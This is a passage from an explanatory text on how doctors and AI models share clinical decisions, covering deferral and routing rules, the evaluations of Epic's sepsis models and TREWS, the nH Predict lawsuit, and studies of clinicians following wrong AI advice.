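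The philosopher Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, replies that medicine has never required doctors to understand why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still can't fully explain lithium. Plausible theories have often misled doctors, so London would rather have careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a defined use. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, agree with Rudin that current explanation methods can't justify an individual decision, but like London they recommend testing the opaque model thoroughly, on varied groups of patients.

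The asthma case shows that such testing has to include more than old records. A neural network with the asthma error would have passed a test on those records, because the asthma patients in them also received intensive care. Testing the error directly would have meant sending asthma patients home. Researchers could have changed only the asthma entry in a record and compared the model's outputs, but they would have had to think of checking asthma. Rudin's argument is strongest for hidden faults like this one, while London's is strongest when an opaque model has already been shown to work in the use the hospital intends.

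Setting aside any legal duty to explain, a hospital should choose a model for a given task by measuring how accurate doctors' decisions are with the best interpretable model and with the best opaque one. Suppose the opaque model is 90% accurate on its own, and doctors catch 20% of its errors but overturn 2% of its right answers. The final decisions are then 90.2% accurate. If doctors catch 40% of the interpretable model's errors, because they can see what it leaves out, and again overturn 2% of its right answers, that model needs to be only about 86.6% accurate on its own to match. In this example, the hospital should choose the interpretable model if the gap between the two models' own accuracies is below about 3.4 points, and the opaque model if the gap is larger. If being able to read the model doesn't help doctors catch errors, even a small gap favours the opaque model.

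### Judging before or after the output

Xu and colleagues also randomized whether participants made a diagnosis before or after seeing the model's. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both laypeople and doctors. But when the model was wrong, seeing its output first led to worse results and usually increased the share of people who were never right. Among doctors who saw written reasons, that share rose by 19 percentage points, though this measure is rough because each doctor saw only two or three wrong outputs.

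Some evidence supports the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The two findings are compatible if early suggestions help doctors consider diseases they would have missed, while making a judgement first protects them from wrong suggestions.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a possible compromise in which the doctor commits to a hypothesis and the model then lists other conditions to consider. This is a sensible default when there is time, and it also lets the override log record the doctor's judgement before they see the model's suggestions. In an emergency, the delay may do more harm than good.

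### Showing uncertainty

A calibrated risk of 10% expresses uncertainty about whether the patient will develop sepsis, but it doesn't show how much the estimate might change with more information. Suppose half the patients who score 10% have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk, and a quick, harmless test would show which group a patient belongs to. With the earlier harm values of 1 for needless treatment and 9 for a missed case, the test would reduce the average harm from 0.9 to 0.5. If the two risks were 9% and 11%, it would reduce the average harm by only 0.05. A doctor who sees just "10%" can't tell these situations apart. A range of possible risks can show whether a test is worthwhile, though it doesn't change the best choice between treating and waiting now.

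A second model can provide such a range. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models on slightly different records from a selective American university to predict which applicants it would admit. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave 73% of 19,545 applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. Admissions readers saw only one of the two scores, chosen at random, beside the rest of the application, with no measure of uncertainty.

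Where the models disagreed, showing readers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Lee and colleagues conclude that readers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that range would have improved their chances by about a quarter.

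The experiment also can't show that readers used the scores well. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but the models were trained to predict admission, so this would have happened even if no reader had looked at a score. No reader saw a range, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

People can misread signs of uncertainty. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw the model's separate results from each source. They followed the advice more often when the two results agreed, although the researchers had chosen cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the results matched. Seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. Before a hospital shows doctors such a signal, it should check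 past cases to see whether disagreement predicts errors, and tell the doctors how strongly it does.

Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) asked to see how uncertain the predictions were, though some worried about having too much to read. Their request is a good reason to test a display of uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the display would help them decide when to override the model.

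### Highlighting facts instead of recommending

Software can also show the expert the facts that matter most in the case instead of a recommendation. A trader might see that a share leaves a major index tomorrow, and a doctor might see that a patient's kidney function has halved since Monday. Guo and Spiess argue that such facts are easy to verify and to combine with private information. If the software copies the facts straight from the record, a language model can choose which ones to highlight but can't invent any.

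In their mathematical model, an algorithm sees all the facts about a case and can reveal at most k of them. The result depends on how the reader interprets the selection. Suppose a record has 20 findings, each with an independent 10% chance of being abnormal, and the software highlights up to three abnormal ones. If it highlights two, a "sophisticated" reader infers that the other 18 are normal, because the software would have highlighted a third abnormal finding if there were one. A "naive" reader ignores how the software chose and expects 1.8 of the other 18 to be abnormal on average.

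Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best selection of facts for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable. Such a selection can also be arbitrarily bad for naive readers, because it may convey information through the choice of facts, which they don't know how to interpret. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, which is computationally feasible when the number of facts shown is fixed.

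They tested this in a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated readers' loss by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It even worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because the algorithm could withhold misleading ones. The simulation favours the algorithm because its inputs include everything that determines the loss, whereas a sepsis model's inputs don't include whether the patient has sepsis. A doctor who sees only highlighted facts also has to weigh them unaided, and Meehl's formulas did that weighing as well as clinicians or better.

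A trial with physicians gives another reason not to drop recommendations too quickly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult cases each. They saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

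| What physicians saw | Best-rated choices by physicians | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians did significantly better when shown one recommendation than when shown options to avoid, though no display differed significantly from no advice. The team had expected the less prescriptive displays to protect physicians from bad advice. Many physicians who saw a poor recommendation chose a similar treatment, such as a little more fluid or a lower dose, and these adjustments were often good. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and most of these had seen a single recommendation. Some who saw several options complained that conflicting suggestions were presented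 with similar confidence.

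## Dividing cases between model and expert in advance

In all of these trials, the expert had to decide in each case whether to trust the model. A hospital can instead decide this beforehand by routing, which means assigning each case to the model or to an expert by a fixed rule. A chest X-ray that the model scores as almost certainly normal might go straight into the record, while a radiologist reads a doubtful one without seeing the score. With routing, the radiologist can't make a false override but also can't catch the model's mistakes.

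### An example with three bands

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases with known outcomes. For each case, it has the model's answer, the model's confidence, and the decision a doctor made without seeing either. It sorts the cases into three bands by the model's confidence and counts the model's and the doctors' errors in each band.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model's errors | Doctor's errors | Better choice |
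|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 7 (1%) | 21 (3%) | Model |
| Medium | 200 | 16 (8%) | 12 (6%) | Doctor |
| Low | 100 | 25 (25%) | 12 (12%) | Doctor |
| All | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) | 45 (4.5%) | |

If each band goes to either the model or the doctors, whichever makes fewer errors in it, the total is 7 + 12 + 12 = 31 errors, or 3.1%. Doctors also read 300 cases instead of 1,000. If they have time for only 100, they should read the low-confidence cases, where they improve most on the model, for a total of 35 errors.

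Doctors with the last word on every case could do equally well, but if they overturned only 1% of the model's right answers, they would need to catch 55% of its errors to get the total down to 31. The endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' analysis caught 42% of errors and overturned 5.5% of right answers.

Routing reduces errors here only because the doctor and the model are each better on different cases. If the doctor were better in every band, routing could save time but could not reduce errors.

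### The reject option

The oldest routing rule uses nothing but the model's own probability. In 1970 Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, an ability now known as the reject option. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral to a person cost c. If the model gives a probability p that the answer is yes, its best guess is wrong with a probability of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The system should refer the case when that probability is greater than c. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, the rule is therefore

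- answer yes if p is above 1 − c
- answer no if p is below c
- refer the case otherwise.

With c = 0.2, the model answers when p is above 80% or below 20%. If c is 0.5 or more, the model never refers anything, because even a coin toss has an average loss of only 0.5.

The same reasoning works when one error is worse than the other. In the earlier sepsis example, needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 9. Suppose the doctor's time for a referral counts as 0.3 units. If p is the patient's risk of sepsis, treating without a referral is better when 1 − p is below 0.3, which means a risk above 70%. Waiting without a referral is better when 9p is below 0.3, which means a risk below 3.3%. Doctors get everyone in between, including patients near the 10% decision threshold, where even the better of treating and waiting does the most harm on average.

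Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but they rarely are in practice, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. A hospital using a sepsis model this way should therefore check calibration near both cut-offs, 3.3% and 70%, because a model that is well calibrated overall could still be poorly calibrated at either one.

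### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, as if doctors were equally accurate on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would refer those cases, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor in the three-band example erred in 30% of the low-confidence cases, those cases should stay with the model, which errs in 25% of them.

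Madras and his co-workers named their alternative learning to defer. "Defer" here means that the system hands the case to a person, the reverse of its meaning in the rest of this subject. The method trains the system to minimize

total loss = model's loss on the cases it decides + expert's loss on the cases it hands over

If the loss is a count of errors, the total loss in the three-band example is 7 + 24 = 31. Chow's rule replaces the second term with a constant c times the number of cases handed over to the expert. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when the expert's loss is the same on every case.

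Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for minimizing errors: hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. Training a network to follow that rule is awkward, because training works by small adjustments and a count of errors changes in jumps. They solve this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total share of 1 among the answers, and its penalty on each past case is

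−log(share on the right answer) − e × log(share on "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert was right about that case and 0 if not. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain readings have sepsis, and that doctors are right about 80% of them. The average penalty is lowest when the shares on "sepsis", "no sepsis" and "defer" are in the proportions 70 : 30 : 80, or about 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the doctor gets the case.

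Training the model and the routing rule together also lets a limited model specialize in the cases that experts find hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs, using labels from online workers to simulate an average person, who was right 95.2% of the time. Their method reached 96.3% accuracy. Training a model separately and then comparing its confidence with the person's expected accuracy to route each case reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone. Most of their other experts were invented, with error rates the researchers chose, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with doctors.

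In one of their experiments, a model that looked for offensive tweets wrongly flagged harmless ones 22.6 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. For a simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When a rule divided the tweets between the model and the expert by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. A hospital therefore has to measure how the combined system treats each group of patients, since testing the model and the doctors separately won't reveal such an effect.

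### Radiologists who gained little from advice

The best evidence for dividing cases between model and expert in advance comes from the radiology experiment mentioned earlier. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. Five senior chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

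The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

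Agarwal and colleagues traced the lack of improvement to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight and counting shared evidence twice, the two mistakes described earlier. In the best-fitting description, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight.

The researchers used these data to calculate the best way to divide the work. For each level of the AI's score, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI, counting the harm from errors plus $10 for each human reading. The results for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, depended on the price put on a missed diagnosis. When that price was below $100, the best division left almost every case to the AI. Radiologists read no more than about 51% of cases at any price, most of them without the AI's advice. The most accurate division caused less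 harm from errors than having an unaided radiologist read every case, and it saved $4.90 a case in radiologists' time.

If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, it would have been best to show them the AI's advice on most of the cases they read. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI therefore rests on mistakes that training might correct. The division is also a calculation that nobody has tested in a clinic. Agarwal and colleagues note that routing may change what people expect of their cases. Radiologists who know they receive only doubtful X-rays already know something about each one, unlike the unaided radiologists in the experiment.

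A middle course is to let the expert decide every case but give advice only on some. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had people online make 25 imaginary hiring decisions each, with recommendations from different algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that advice changes people's minds only where they are uncertain. People who used it did better than both people without advice and any of the algorithms alone. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, add that experts spend time resolving disagreements with an AI, so a system should withhold advice whose expected benefit doesn't justify that time. On a hospital ward, selective advice works better than full routing because a doctor still sees every patient and can notice a broken-leg cue.

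### Breast screening

A hospital usually can't retrain a model it has bought, so it can't use Mozannar and Sontag's method directly. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that works without altering the model. CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score. It then refers a new case to clinicians if they are more likely to be right at that case's score. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because the data are sparse. The British mammograms used to fit the rule included only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases.

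Dvijotham and his co-workers tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a further opinion can settle disagreements. CoDoC detected cancer at the same rate as this procedure, while giving 25% fewer false alarms and reducing the clinicians' workload by 66%.

A different setting raised the share of cancers found from 67.6% to 71.0% but lowered the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 96.1% to 95.1%. That is about 14 more cancers found and 250 more healthy women recalled. The researchers classed the 95.1% as no worse than before because they had allowed for a fall of up to 5 points, enough to more than double the false alarms.

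In tests with five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis on X-rays, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of them. For the other two, no rule based on their scores could have improved results significantly. All of these tests used past records, and Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the medical setting as hypothetical.

Researchers in Sweden tested routing during actual breast screening in the MASAI trial, which randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, an AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

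Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true effect could be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline is uncertain. The trial did establish that having one radiologist instead of two read many of the scans had not raised interval cancers by 20% or more, the limit set in advance.

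Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Together with the interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, while others might never have caused harm, and we can't tell from these figures how many there were of each.

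The MASAI trial is strong evidence that an AI's score can identify which mammograms are worth a second reading. It did not test leaving any result to the AI alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### How routing fails

A routing rule based on confidence never sends the model's confident errors to an expert. In the three-band example, 7 of the 31 remaining errors are in the high-confidence band, and no doctor sees them before they take effect. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity, where the model can't separate the possible answers, from novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. A rule like Chow's deals with ambiguity but can miss novelty, which needs a separate check before the model runs. A chemist could send a person any molecule structurally very different from the training compounds, whatever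 the model's confidence. Such checks also miss some novel cases, such as the dogs that passed for familiar images.

The hospital can estimate how often the model's high-confidence predictions are wrong by following up a random sample of them. Suppose it checks 300 such cases and launches an investigation when at least 7 are wrong. If the model's true error rate is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If the rate has risen to 3%, where the doctor would be as accurate as the model, the hospital has about a four in five chance of detecting the rise.

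Routing also changes the experts' work. They stop practising on easy cases, which may be where they learn what normal looks like, and researchers have measured some loss of skill among doctors who work with AI. The cases left to them are also harder and take longer. If a doctor spends 2 minutes on a high-confidence case, 6 on a medium one and 10 on a low one, routing removes 70% of the cases but only 39% of the work. A hospital that cut its staff by 70% would leave the remaining doctors badly overloaded. Routing would also raise the doctors' recorded error rate from 4.5% to 8%, even without any loss of skill, because the easy cases would no longer count towards it.

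If fatigue or lack of practice then raised the doctors' error rates by half, to 9% and 18%, the total would rise from 31 errors to 43, and the model would become the better choice for the medium band. Some researchers are trying to build workload into the rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that controls how much work each expert receives.

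Even a well-made rule goes out of date when the model or the experts change. If an upgrade halved the model's errors in every band, the medium cases should go to the model, and the doctor would barely beat it on the low ones. An upgrade can also change what a score means. MASAI used Transpara 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing Interval Cancers*, and a hospital with another version can't assume that a score of 10 identifies the same women. The experts change when trainees arrive or senior staff retire. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is part of the research on routing rules that keep learning as the experts change.

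Once routing begins, the hospital no longer sees what doctors would have decided in the cases it gives to the model, so it can't tell whether the rule is still right. It can fix this by mixing the random sample of high-confidence cases into the doctors' ordinary work and having them read those cases without seeing the model's answers. This also gives the doctors some practice on easy cases. To keep the medium and low bands up to date, the hospital only has to log the model's answers there without showing them to the doctors.

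## Clinical decision support: what happened when doctors and hospitals deferred

A hospital can run most of the checks described so far on its own records before it starts using a model. Hundreds of American hospitals instead installed a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, before anyone outside Epic had published a test of it. They deferred to Epic's account of its own model, and their doctors then had to decide how to respond to its alerts.

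### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. It was a simple but proprietary weighted formula that gave every patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first widely noticed outside test. It used records from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

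In pairs of patients where one developed sepsis and the other didn't, Epic's sepsis model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says Epic had reported 76–83% on the same measure. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Of those, 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

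The cases that matter most for overriding are those doctors had not already treated. Of the 843 cases the model caught, doctors gave antibiotics promptly in 660, so it identified only 183 that they had not treated in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged. Excluding the 660 leaves 183 cases among 6,311 flagged stays, or about 3%, well below the 10% threshold in the earlier example. The true share was somewhat higher, because some patients without sepsis were presumably already on antibiotics for other infections, but it would reach 10% only if nearly three-quarters of the false alarms were for such patients. A Michigan doctor who examined a flagged patient, saw no reason to treat and dismissed the alert was therefore usually right.

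Epic replied that the study had set the alert threshold too low, which would be expected to produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The 63% doesn't depend on the threshold.

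Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to Epic's definition of sepsis. Its developers counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. It also took antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and started treatment could raise the score, then read the higher score as independent support for the suspicion. This is the double counting described earlier, applied to the doctor's own judgement. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on a later study of the model, makes the same point about blood cultures, which doctors order only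 once symptoms have appeared.

Michigan's result fell within the range of outside tests of the first version, which ran from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Those hospitals most need help finding sepsis. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

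One hospital system did get good results from Epic's early warning system by also sending its alerts to a pharmacist. Over five months, it randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to standard care or to care with these alerts. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, an account by the people who ran the project, reports that the pharmacist alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, and that withholding the system from other emergency patients came to seem unethical. They had an interest in the project's success, but random assignment makes this better evidence of benefit than any accuracy figure. Even a weak alert can help if it reaches someone who can speed up needed treatment.

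### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that did not exist when it built the first model. The new version combines many decision trees, so nobody could follow its calculation even with the full code. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients.

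Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version did better at all four, ranking patients correctly 82–92% of the time, compared with 65–84% for the first. The table shows how the second version performed when each health system set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

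| Health system | Correct ranking | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but been well below the alert threshold at Emory, so a doctor who moves between hospitals can't rely on their old sense of what counts as a high score.

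Most alerts are still false. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so unless the hospital silenced repeats, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals to discard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour, so the model could not reliably help those patients.

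The study may have a flaw. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. The number of sepsis cases didn't rise when the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by running the second version on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model ranked the same patients correctly 89% of the time under Sepsis-3, 94% under the definition that Medicare (public health insurance for older Americans) uses to judge hospitals, and 85% under one used for public health statistics.

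The 89% also overstates how well the model would work for a doctor on a ward. In two-thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, so much of the model's success came from separating them from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the figure was 75%. It was also 75% when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected. Excluding scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics caused no such drop. The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

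Neither study measured whether the new model saves lives. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

### TREWS and the prompt response

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in which clinicians open a page for each alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, the system raised alerts in about 7% of visits (31,591 of 469,419). Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

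These numbers don't measure the same thing as the Michigan ones, although they look much better. At clinicians' request, developers had made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, which reduces false alarms but delays alerts. The 38% is also based on clinicians' own verdicts. Clinicians rejected about six in ten of the alerts they evaluated from a system generally counted as a success, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that a hospital's model or its doctors are failing.

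In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study, Adams and colleagues compared hospital death rates among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of about 19%.

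Nobody assigned patients to quick or slow confirmation, however. Clinicians confirm obvious cases faster, and those cases may also be easier to treat. A crowded ward may be slow to confirm alerts and slow at everything else. Statistical adjustment can remove only recorded differences. Every patient in the comparison also had a TREWS alert, so the study is about the value of responding promptly, and a hospital without the system might do as well if its doctors were as quick. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health on April 30, 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Medical Device Network identifies the device as part of the TREWS platform.

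### The dispute over nH Predict

Clinicians could reject an alert from Epic or TREWS, but a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns staff who allegedly had little freedom to reject a model's estimates. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the model, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

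The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the insurer cut off payment based on the nH Predict model's predictions, overriding the patients' own doctors, and that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. It calls nH Predict a guide to the care a patient may need and says that physicians make coverage decisions based on the terms of the plan.

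If the allegation about the 1% target is true, the staff could hardly override the model. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction is an average, and many patients with the same recorded facts will need several days more or less than predicted. If the target applied to a whole caseload, an employee could give one patient extra days only by offsetting them with shorter stays for other patients.

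The complaint also alleges that the model has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten patients who appeal a denial win. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals, and nobody knows how the other 998 would have been decided. This is the selective labels problem again. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is a poor estimate of the model's error rate. Such a high reversal rate is still a good reason to audit a random sample of uncontested denials.

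In February 2025 the judge let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and dismissed the rest. The surviving claims rest on statements to members in plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

### Following wrong advice

Individual doctors can give up their own judgement without a manager telling them to. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating they believed was an AI's. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below is an average of the two middle columns, weighted by the proportions of correct and wrong ratings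 in those 40 scans.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The other two groups rejected enough right suggestions, and accepted enough wrong ones, that they did worse than if they had copied every suggestion.

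The experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways. No hospital would keep a system that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% also compares how people did with right suggestions and with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same people would have done with no suggestion.

A smaller study did compare readers' performance with and without AI prompts, using ten British breast-screening readers and 60 cases. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. When the AI misses a cancer, readers have no mark prompting them to check that spot, as they would with a false alarm. Doctors also defer to wrong advice when they think it comes from people. In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from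 an AI or a human expert.

Training doesn't reliably prevent doctors from deferring to a model's errors. In a randomized trial, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions available. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted clinically serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't eliminate the harm from bad suggestions, but the trial can't show whether it reduced that harm, because every participant had taken the course.

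In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 written recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and were told after every case whether the advice had been right. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. They rated their trust in the wrong advice about three-quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale, so many had some sense that the advice was poor and accepted it anyway.

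By the earlier formula, people who catch 50% of errors and reject 16% of right answers improve accuracy if the model is less than about 75% accurate and reduce it if the model is more accurate than that. This assumes they replace each wrong answer they reject with a right one, which the study didn't ask them to do. The study was also a pilot among paid online participants, mostly nurses, whose credentials nobody checked.

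### When patients' outcomes contradict the model

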